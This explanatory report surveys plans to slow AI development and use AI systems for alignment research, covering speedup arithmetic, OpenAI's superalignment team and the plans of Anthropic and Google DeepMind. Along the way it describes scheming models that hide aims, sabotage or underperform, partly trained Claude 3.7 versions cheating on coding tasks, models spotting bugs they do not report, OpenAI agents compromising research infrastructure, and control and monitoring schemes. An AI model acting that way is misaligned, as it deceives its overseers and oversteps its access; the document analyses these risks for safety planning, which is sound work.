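# Plans to slow AI development and use AI systems to do alignment research

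## How a slowdown and AI-led alignment research are meant to work together

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. AI companies and independent researchers have published several plans for using AI to help do this research. The plans differ a good deal, but in all of them developers first build AI systems up to some level of ability. They then slow or stop building more powerful systems and use the ones they already have for alignment research, moving on only when they know how to make the next systems safe.

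In these plans, a slowdown means that AI capabilities grow more slowly than they could, and a pause means that they stop growing at a given level. Existing models stay in use in both cases. The plans depend on this because those models are supposed to become automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do the research themselves, from proposing ideas to running experiments.

Delaying superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would give society more time to prepare for it and to solve the problems it brings, Daniel Kokotajlo argues in Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. The argument for using AI in the meantime starts from the possibility that any delay will be short. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes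 two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. This loop has already begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely improve the methods for making their successors safe. Carlsmith expects disaster if the capabilities loop runs on fast AI labour while alignment research is limited by the pace of a small number of humans, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back for a long time.

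### The researchers may be part of the problem

The AI systems doing alignment research could themselves be misaligned. The most serious form of this is scheming, in which an AI system deliberately hides its aims from its developers, for instance by behaving well only when they test it. A scheming system could plant subtle errors in its results or do worse work than it is capable of. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that reviewers in physics or biology have seldom had to guard against this kind of sabotage, so the good record of ordinary scientific review is only partly reassuring.

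AI control refers to safeguards meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes proposals to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. But *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that control will become infeasible once systems are capable enough.

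The handoff lies beyond that ceiling. It is the point at which people let AI systems manage safety work, build successors and set strategy without checking each step. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an AI Futures Project draft, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. A programmer hands off trust by accepting AI-written code while knowing that the AI could have hidden a security hole in it. A child king whose vizier runs the kingdom has handed off decisions, even if the king's word is still law. Using AI systems for alignment research is not necessarily a handoff, since people can still supervise and judge the work.

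How well people can judge alignment research depends on the kind of work. They can repeat an experiment or verify a proof. Conceptual arguments about systems that nobody has built yet are hard to check because no test or quick human review can establish their quality.

All of this takes time. If a developer acting alone stops for longer than its lead time, the months or years by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, that rival will overtake it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, places the leading company's competitors 3 to 9 months behind. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan for one responsible company, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. To get more time than its lead allows, a developer would have to persuade or force its rivals to slow down too.

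### Two measures of speed

Claims about how much AI accelerates research use at least two different measures, and confusing them can make a modest gain look enormous.

The progress multiplier comes from *AI 2027*. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. *AI 2027* counts only progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable systems, and leaves out gains from buying more chips. The multiplier measures the overall pace of this progress, including the days researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

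*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a labour acceleration of Y as AI being as useful to a company as having its employees run Y times faster, with the same computing power for experiments. Employees who think and type four times faster still have to wait for the same chips, so research as a whole speeds up by less than four times.

How much less? Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is

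labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute fixed, a labour acceleration of 4 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The essay also assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, which reduces the overall gain to about 1.75. These constants are guesses. The essay also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the algorithmic figure to about 1.5 and 2.6 respectively.

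The essay responds to a document in which Anthropic reported that a new model, Mythos Preview, had made its staff about four times as productive. The essay argues that if this meant a true labour acceleration of 4, AI could be much closer to automating its own development than the author had thought. The author's best guess for the true acceleration was about 1.55.

The relevant measure for alignment is the safety speedup, the factor by which AI accelerates safety and alignment research. Neither of the previous measures captures this, and it may differ from the factor for capabilities research. Applying a multiplier from *AI 2027* to alignment research assumes that the two kinds of research are equally easy to automate.

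### The basic sum

Let T be the calendar time a slowdown provides, in years, and s the safety speedup. Let W be the amount of alignment research needed, in years of ordinary human research without AI. The plan can work only if

T × s ≥ W.

Six months at a speedup of 10 gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 years of research. That is just enough to solve a problem that would take human researchers five years. If the problem would take them twenty years, the developers need two years at the same speedup, or six months at a speedup of 40. Kokotajlo and colleagues do the same arithmetic for capabilities and calculate that a speedup of 100 fits five to ten years of research into 18 to 36 days.

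There are three ways to satisfy the inequality. W might be small, because alignment is easier than many researchers fear. T might be large, because AI progress is slow anyway or because governments enforce a long pause. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on a small W or a large T. The remaining way is to make s large, which explains the interest in automated alignment researchers.

Nobody knows what W is, and it is not fixed. A company that moves staff and chips from capabilities to safety gets more safety research done each year, even without help from AI. W may also depend on which models are available to study. The *Distillation* suggests that safety work could be more useful when researchers can examine more powerful systems, so a later slowdown might leave less work to do, as well as AI systems that can do it faster. The sum also treats all research as interchangeable, when ten years'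 worth of experiments may not make up for a missing idea.

### The steps that stay slow

The s in the sum has to be an average over the whole of the research, slow steps included. Suppose AI makes most of the work s times faster, but a share f stays at human speed. A year's worth of research then takes f years for the slow part and (1 − f)/s years for everything else, so the overall speedup is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

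Suppose AI cannot speed up 10% of the research (f = 10%) but does the rest 50 times faster (s = 50). For a year's worth of research, the slow tenth takes 0.1 years and the rest takes 0.018, which is about six weeks in total, with more than five spent on the slow part. The overall speedup is about 8.5, not 50, so six months of slowdown provide a little over four years of research instead of twenty-five. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

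| Share of work at human speed | Overall speedup if AI does the rest 10x faster | 50x faster | 250x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 72 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The same effect appears in forecasts of capabilities research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, algorithmic progress as a whole would be only about 5 times faster, because experiments would still have to run and people would still have to discuss the results. Their estimate of the overall speedup later rises to 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times as AI takes over more of the process. By the formula above, a speedup of 2,000 requires that no more than one part in 2,000 of the work stays at human speed. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from this difficulty.

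The formula can be too pessimistic, however, because f can change. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could get more out of the same chips, for example by designing better experiments or running them at a smaller scale, and put the overall pace at perhaps 2 to 20 times today's. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* imagines a company with fewer and less able researchers, who have a fiftieth of the usual working time. It guesses that a normal company would need at most about a tenth of its available time to match the slow company's total progress. If slowing researchers down reduces progress that much, speeding them up should increase it a lot too.

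Alignment research also has to wait for people to understand what the AI systems produce. The *Distillation* predicts that this will become the limit at some point. Smarter systems would then not yield more usable research, because people would have to hold them back until they understood enough to be sure the work was correct. A developer can always raise the overall speedup by checking less, but checking is also a defence against sabotage, so it is much harder to give up than waiting for chips.

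### When to stop, and what else speeds up

According to Redwood Research, less capable AI systems are less likely to scheme, easier to control and less able to seize power. They also speed up alignment research less. If alignment needs five years of human research, a model that doubles the pace would cut that to two and a half years, still far longer than any company's lead in these scenarios. A model that multiplies the pace by ten would cut it to six months, but may be capable enough to undermine the research it is doing.

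Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity given the safeguards around them. If developers can manage only a limited amount of restraint, he argues, this is a good time to use it, because an earlier pause would give the time to slower researchers and a later one would mean working with systems that could already take over. He is less sure that the sweet spot exists. It may be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can make use of it, or they may fail to get good work out of the models they have. One argument for starting earlier is that practice at restraint could make later restraint easier. Another is that others have good reason to doubt a developer's promise to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

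The other half of the dilemma is that whatever speeds up alignment research usually speeds up capabilities research too. Both consist largely of writing code and running experiments on AI models, and *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* predicts that automation will speed up capabilities research much more. But even an equal speedup would not make a race safer. Suppose that, without AI's help, alignment would take five years of research and a dangerous system would take two. When the dangerous system arrived, three years of alignment work would remain undone. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, the dangerous system would arrive in under two and a half months, with the same three years' worth of alignment work still undone.

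If a developer holds capabilities constant for six months while alignment research continues at ten times its normal speed, the pause covers the five years of research. With human researchers alone, it would have to last the full five years. This is the main reason for combining the two measures. The combination is fragile because, throughout those six months, the developer has a model that it could use to build a successor instead, and its rivals may have one too.

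### Five questions for any such plan

1. Which model does the work? Its abilities determine both how much it helps and how dangerous it is to use.
2. How fast does alignment research go with its help, counting experiments, human review and every other slow step?
3. How long does the slowdown last? A company spending its own lead may have months, while an agreement between governments could provide years.
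4. Who must agree to it? That could be the leadership of one company, all the leading companies, or the United States and China.
5. How do people check the work, particularly the hard-to-check parts, and what happens if they cannot tell whether it is sound?

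## OpenAI's superalignment plan and what became of it

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. It also promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work.

OpenAI aligned ChatGPT mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. The method works only while people can tell which answer is better, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to judge the answers of systems much smarter than themselves. It had no replacement method, and planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence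 step by step.

The idea goes back at least to 2022, when OpenAI described three stages in *Our approach to alignment research*: train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, then train them to do alignment research. Reuters described the 2023 plan in the same terms, in a story that the South China Morning Post ran as *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'*.

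Leike gave his own reasons in another 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the essay point by point in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). Leike argued that an AI system doing alignment research would not need perfect alignment or a lasting memory to be useful. It also would not have to compete for customers, so OpenAI could accept a safer but less capable version. He called this target a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

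### Training a researcher and testing it

The team first needed a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge. One part of its answer was scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the example of one model pointing to a bug in a program written by another, which a person can confirm much more easily than find alone. OpenAI had already tried something similar with GPT-3.5. Leike told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people checking summaries found 50% more flaws when they could read the model's criticisms. The team also wanted to learn how training a model on tasks people can check affects its behaviour on tasks they can't check.

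The next step in the plan was to validate the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside its neural network. Leike wanted to keep these tests out of training, because a model trained until it passes a test may have learned only to pass that test.

Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and test whether its methods detected them. Leike suggested giving such a model a harmless secret goal, such as running a command that does nothing, so that any model the methods missed would do no damage.

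Alignment research has no set of known correct answers to check against, so Leike proposed measuring oversight with planted flaws. Researchers take a sound program and put a subtle bug in it. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to describe what is wrong with the flawed one. If the first copy nearly always picks out the flawed program but the second mentions the bug only half the time, the model can detect bugs that it doesn't report to its overseers. Leike called the difference between the two success rates the discriminator-critique gap. Filan objected that both copies might learn to identify what people think is a flaw instead of actual flaws. Leike agreed that this was a serious worry and hoped to find out by experiment how often it happens.

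The plan assumes that judging research is easier than doing it. Leike thought it was, because choosing a good phone is easier than building one and reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it. Mowshowitz doubted this. Leike's essay cited a 77% rate of agreement between academic reviewers on whether to accept a paper. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so more than a tenth of the verdicts are mistaken even if reviewers are always right when they agree. Mowshowitz also argued that the average case matters little, since deception would occur where checking is hard. Leike told Filan that experts disagree about which alignment research is promising, which is a difficulty for a plan that needs people to recognise good research by an AI.

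### Millions of virtual researchers

Leike wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, and spoke of 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much output. By Amdahl's law, if the 1% or 0.1% of tasks left to humans had taken the same share of the total time before automation, the overall speedup could be at most 100 or 1,000 times. Those tasks could easily take a much larger share, which would lower the cap.

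Leike's account of the work suggests that they might. He expected the rest of the industry to automate writing code and running experiments, because capabilities research needs them too. That left the superalignment team to automate the work of deciding what to investigate and how to think about problems that still confuse the field. People would find this part the hardest to check.

The team assumed that OpenAI or somebody else would soon train a model that could do research, and saw its own job as making that model trustworthy rather than building it. The team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found it of little use.

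About 20 people worked on the team in the summer of 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to grow beyond 100. He expected the real growth to come from millions of virtual AI workers. If AI progress became very fast, he said, automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. These figures measure labour, so overall progress would rise by less.

Under Leike's timetable, the team would want to know by mid-2025 which alignment techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. That would leave only a year to use it to align superintelligence. Leike gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually working. Traders on a play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within four years.

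### Does the first researcher already have to be aligned?

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that the plan was fundamentally flawed. He said a human-level AI could do great harm before anyone got it to work on safety, so developers must solve alignment before they build one. Leike replied on Twitter that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system did not exceed human level.

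Leike gave a fuller answer in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. It would be insane to write a modern compiler directly in machine instructions, but programmers can write a very simple one that way and use it to build the next. He also thought AI was moving through the range of human ability slowly enough that models would for a time be both useful for alignment research and still manageable.

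He told Filan that OpenAI could find that period by measuring how good a model was at lying or at copying itself off the company's computers, and comparing this with how much it helped with research. OpenAI could also keep the tasks small, since a model does not need long-term goals of its own to read a finished paper and suggest the next experiment.

This is a good answer to the claim that developers must solve the whole problem first, but it does not show that the useful period exists. As Leike often pointed out, models are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so a system could become a dangerous hacker before it became a good alignment researcher. When Wiblin raised this possibility, Leike was optimistic that the useful work would come first, but said that OpenAI would have to measure it. Later events count against that hope. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*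 (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Seven weeks later, it announced that its systems had reached the level of a research intern.

The plan also needs every generation of AI to help align the next. Mowshowitz compared this to a game of telephone, in which each step adds errors and nothing removes them. Leike answered that a model might contribute only an idea for a better training method. If people then train the next model themselves with that method, the first model's faults need not carry over. This answer works for ideas that people can test, but it is less reassuring about the later steps, when the ideas come from systems that people no longer understand. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work. But in June 2026 he still saw no compelling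 evidence that they would keep working as AI moved beyond human level, according to Tom Reed's summary of an 80,000 Hours interview.

### A deadline and a budget, but no slowdown

OpenAI did not promise to hold back capabilities if the alignment work was late. Its announcement addressed failure only in a footnote, where the company hoped its findings would at least help it and others to plan. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if the team had not succeeded within four years. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to halt, but worried that it would give OpenAI a stronger motive to fool itself into thinking the team had succeeded.

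Filan asked Leike what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but the alignment methods did not. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public, and that what it did next would depend on the state of the world. He told Wiblin that in that situation he would want all the leading companies to get together, put more resources into alignment and slow down capabilities development.

But Leike wanted a plan that could succeed even if nobody got any extra time. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors could carry on. If they all agreed to stop, new startups could take their place, and chips would keep getting cheaper.

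In the basic inequality, T × s ≥ W, OpenAI took whatever time (T) the race allowed and tried to make the safety speedup (s) very large. Leike accepted that automated researchers could speed up capabilities too, but thought alignment would gain more because far fewer people worked on it. Suppose a company adds 1,000 virtual researchers to each field. An alignment field of 100 people becomes eleven times as large, while a capabilities field of 10,000 grows by a tenth. If the company instead divides AI labour in proportion to existing staff, both fields grow by the same factor and alignment gains no advantage. OpenAI's promise to reserve computing power for alignment was important because it was a way to prevent this.

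Leike said that OpenAI's internal safety reviews and the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company could hold back a dangerous model. The board could refuse a release even when there was a commercial reason to go ahead. He also wanted outside auditors and governments to be involved. He worried most about a model that was probably safe but that a few experts still doubted, with every week of delay costing the company something like a billion dollars. He wanted to get much better at measuring alignment so that the argument would not drag on.

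### What happened to the team and the 20%

The board proved to be a weak safeguard. In November 2023 it fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. After the staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever and several others left the board. If the board could not enforce this decision, it would have had trouble blocking the release of a profitable model.

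Sutskever never came back to work. In May 2024 OpenAI announced his departure, Leike resigned a few days later, and the company disbanded the superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members. The team had about 25 people and had existed for ten months.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reports that the superalignment team never received anything close to that 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. They said the team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more. Most of them thought the problem got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said it had existed from the start. The team did publish research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger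 one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. Kahn took their account of the company's approach to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe.

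It is harder to say how badly OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the promise. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Leike had also told Wiblin that the computing power was for the whole problem, not only for his team, so other teams' alignment work might have counted. OpenAI had called Leike's team its chief bet on the problem, and none of this explains why that team had so much trouble getting chips.

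The computing power OpenAI promised might not have been enough even if the company had delivered all of it. The promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' computing power grows quickly. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, that allocation would shrink to 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. By then, on Leike's timetable, the automated researcher would be almost ready, and alignment would need far more computing power. Leike was confident that he could get more if he had a good plan for using it, but the refused requests suggest that he was too optimistic.

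Leike moved to Anthropic, another leading AI company, and his idea remained in use after the team disbanded. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* still uses an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product) as the milestone to aim for.

### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set new dates for automating research. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman said in a livestream that the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the more advanced system.

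OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The system planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

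Leike had hoped to mostly finish an automated alignment researcher by the middle of 2026. OpenAI's AI intern arrived at about that time, but it mostly does work he expected the industry to automate anyway. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Its target date for the full AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after the deadline for solving superintelligence alignment.

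The purpose has also changed. In 2023 Leike told Wiblin that his team was not trying to train a good machine learning researcher, and that doing so would not particularly help alignment. OpenAI now wants to build a system that advances both AI capabilities and alignment, and points out that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. How much it does will depend on how many chips and agents the company assigns to it.

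OpenAI's 2026 post does not mention reserving a share for alignment, so the 20% pledge has no successor. The company describes alignment and safety work as central to the effort and promises to slow or stop development that it cannot make safe enough. But its figures do not show how much of the research effort goes to alignment, because they divide the agents' work by stage, such as designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, without separating safety from capabilities.

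Reserving a share of computing power for alignment would matter even during a slowdown. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted the use of its new Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concluded that when new controls limit one use of computing power, researchers naturally find others. Unless a company sets the freed computing power aside for alignment, slowing down one model may mostly speed up work on the rest.

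## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published safety plans

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published plans in which AI systems take over much of the work of making their successors safe. The two companies differ in how much time they expect to have and in what they would do if it ran out.

### Anthropic's checklist

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out what he thought the company, or another developer in its position, would have to achieve. The essay did not commit Anthropic to anything, and Bowman expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

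Bowman divided the work into three chapters according to how capable the company's best models are. In the first, nobody has yet built transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. The company uses this period to prepare methods for aligning the first such systems. In the second, those systems do the company's "homework" by helping to work out how to align much stronger ones. In the third, the best models are broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for it, because a company that had not solved the main safety problems by then would be unlikely to recover from a major error.

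Bowman thought transformative AI would probably arrive this decade, if it was possible at all, and that substantially superhuman systems could follow within a few months or years. He expected AI to speed up research a great deal during the second chapter, but gave no figure. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought Bowman's definition implied a speedup of more than 10 times, perhaps 30. If alignment research went ten times faster, a second chapter of three months would provide two and a half years' worth of research, and one of two years would provide twenty. The plan depends heavily on how long the chapter lasts, and Bowman warned that it could end abruptly.

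Perhaps the top priority in the first chapter, subject to strict safety rules, was to stay close to the frontier by building models about as capable as the best in the world. Bowman argued that Anthropic could contribute little to safety without access to such models. For similar reasons, he wanted alignment methods that would work in products as well as in the laboratory. The company might manage with a research assistant that only its own experts used, under heavy monitoring, but it also had to survive as a business. However, a company that keeps up with the leaders gives them a reason to go faster, which leaves less time to carry out its own plan.

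Bowman was willing to accept some risk from imperfect alignment in the first transformative systems, because people would not trust them with the most dangerous decisions and would probably notice bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. But before the third chapter, the company would need a complete solution to alignment, or to a related problem such as making AI systems reliably accept correction. Bowman hoped that automated researchers would do much of this work while people still understood enough to judge how it was going.

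*The Checklist* provides for a pause. Under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, the company was to stop developing and deploying new frontier models if it could not make them safe. Bowman admitted that nobody could guarantee when, or whether, adequate safeguards would be ready. He wanted the company to prepare for a pause because one might threaten its survival. This would be an emergency stop by one company, with no assurance that its rivals would wait.

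Greenblatt replied that the plan should aim to buy time from the start. He worried that once a company believed it had solved alignment and handed the big decisions to the government, the default would be to build vastly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between transformative AI and vastly superhuman AI. He preferred to aim for AI about as capable as top human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to it even on questions they could not check. He wanted developers to then have more than three years before competition forced them to build substantially superhuman systems.

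Greenblatt also wanted to use AI labour to make a delay easier to arrange. For example, AI systems could improve satellite tracking of data centres or find better ways to verify that countries were keeping an agreement. In the basic inequality, T × s ≥ W, AI would then increase the time available (T) as well as the safety speedup (s).

Greenblatt and Bowman also differed over how soon a developer needs the strongest protection against theft. Bowman thought the first transformative systems would need protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Greenblatt wanted protection against those attacks too, as soon as AI made capabilities research more than five times as productive. Security matters for any slowdown because a rival that steals the developer's best model wipes out the developer's lead.

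### Catching a misaligned model and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) focuses on the first systems able to do alignment research. At the time, Anthropic thought models that could automate much of AI research were plausibly only a couple of years away. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

The plan assumes that alignment is a problem of intermediate difficulty. Ordinary training could produce a misaligned model, but Anthropic expects that existing methods can work well enough on early human-level systems, at least under good conditions, without any deep breakthrough. Researchers will probably lack a theory good enough to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, so they would rely on noticing failures and correcting them.

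Developers train the model in the usual way and audit it several times during training, using a range of largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour or reading its written reasoning. If one of these "bumpers" gives a warning, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, make a change and try again. Monitoring after release can catch problems they missed. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Its tests showed that partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model were cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

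Anthropic thinks half a dozen good tests together would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system, though it does not expect any one test to be reliable. Suppose each of six tests misses half of all misaligned models. If the tests fail independently, the probability that a misaligned model passes all six is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. If they tend to miss the same models, the probability could be as high as 1 in 2.

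Even independent tests become less reassuring when developers keep trying until a model passes. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models always pass, a model that passes all six tests has only about a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance rises to about 61% with the same tests, because more of the models that pass are misaligned ones the tests missed. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and thinks developers with excellent and varied tests might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three tests could be misled after a handful of attempts.

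A long run of failures would therefore be bad news even if a later attempt succeeded. If its attempts kept failing in consistent ways, Anthropic would change plans and try to explain why alignment looked intractable. It does not say how many failures would prompt this change.

With this approach, developers largely give up on highly confident, principled arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic expects its understanding to resemble that of today's machine learning engineering rather than aerospace engineering. It also expects the approach to start failing on systems that reason much better than people, because they might find ways around the tests that no human had anticipated. By then, it hopes to have automated researchers that can develop better methods.

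Anthropic's plan does not itself include a slowdown, although it may need one. Anthropic says that aligning even a human-level model could be enormously slow and expensive. In that case, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

### Google DeepMind's approach

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that is at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think developers could plausibly build it by 2030. They treat automation as a way to speed up the rest of their work, whereas OpenAI made an automated alignment researcher its main goal in 2023. But they believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety for it to keep up with AI capabilities.

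They expect this because automated research might accelerate progress sharply. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort. In the growth model they use, A grows at the rate

θ × I^λ / A^β.

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort, so I = c × A. The growth rate becomes

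θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is smaller, progress slows. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that runaway acceleration is plausible, though the evidence does not settle the matter. Leaving out the chips needed for experiments makes the model overstate growth, while leaving out the purchase of new chips makes it understate growth.

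Such an acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems, so the plan is to use AI to accelerate safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, but they cannot predict which will gain more later. If capabilities research gains much more, they may need to invest more in using AI for safety, but they leave the details to future work. The missing details are a serious gap, because even equal speedups would not make a race safer.

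The plan also relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each model and find mistakes before the next one is much more capable. In an exchange in *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic cited the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as sudden jumps. A defender replied that the plan was meant to handle larger jumps than those, but conceded that the team could be wrong about future ones.

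Continuity in this sense does not limit how fast capabilities advance in calendar time. If automated researchers made progress ten times faster, a year's worth of new capabilities would arrive in about five weeks without violating the assumption. Safety researchers would then have to do a year's work in those five weeks, including making any decisions still left to people.

For systems too advanced for human researchers to align on their own, Shah and colleagues propose bootstrapping, in which each AI system helps to design and align a stronger one, much as in OpenAI's 2023 plan. This works only if the systems are aligned. AI control, DeepMind's second line of defence, might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it would not make the model try its best to align its successor, and sabotage would be hard to detect in novel research.

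DeepMind's strategy for misalignment has four steps: develop good oversight, find out where a model needs it, defend against models that are misaligned anyway, and test whether all this works. None of these steps is a slowdown. Shah and colleagues leave governance out of the plan, although they call it at least as important as the technical work. They also warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a reckless rival races ahead. That is a good reason not to rely on slowing down alone, but it means the plan deals with a shortage of time mainly through faster safety research.

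### A chain of eight conditions

Michael Dickens thinks DeepMind's plan is the best that any leading AI company has published, but that too many things have to go right for it to work. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, lists eight conditions:

1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once new capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
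3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI used for bootstrapping is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it does not need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
7. AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival.
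8. AI below the level of superintelligence can solve alignment.

In Dickens's view, the plan fails if any of these conditions fails, so it may be unlikely to work even if each condition is likely to hold. If each of the eight conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. At 80% each, it is about 17%. For the plan to have even a 50% chance of working, each condition would need a nearly 92% chance of holding.

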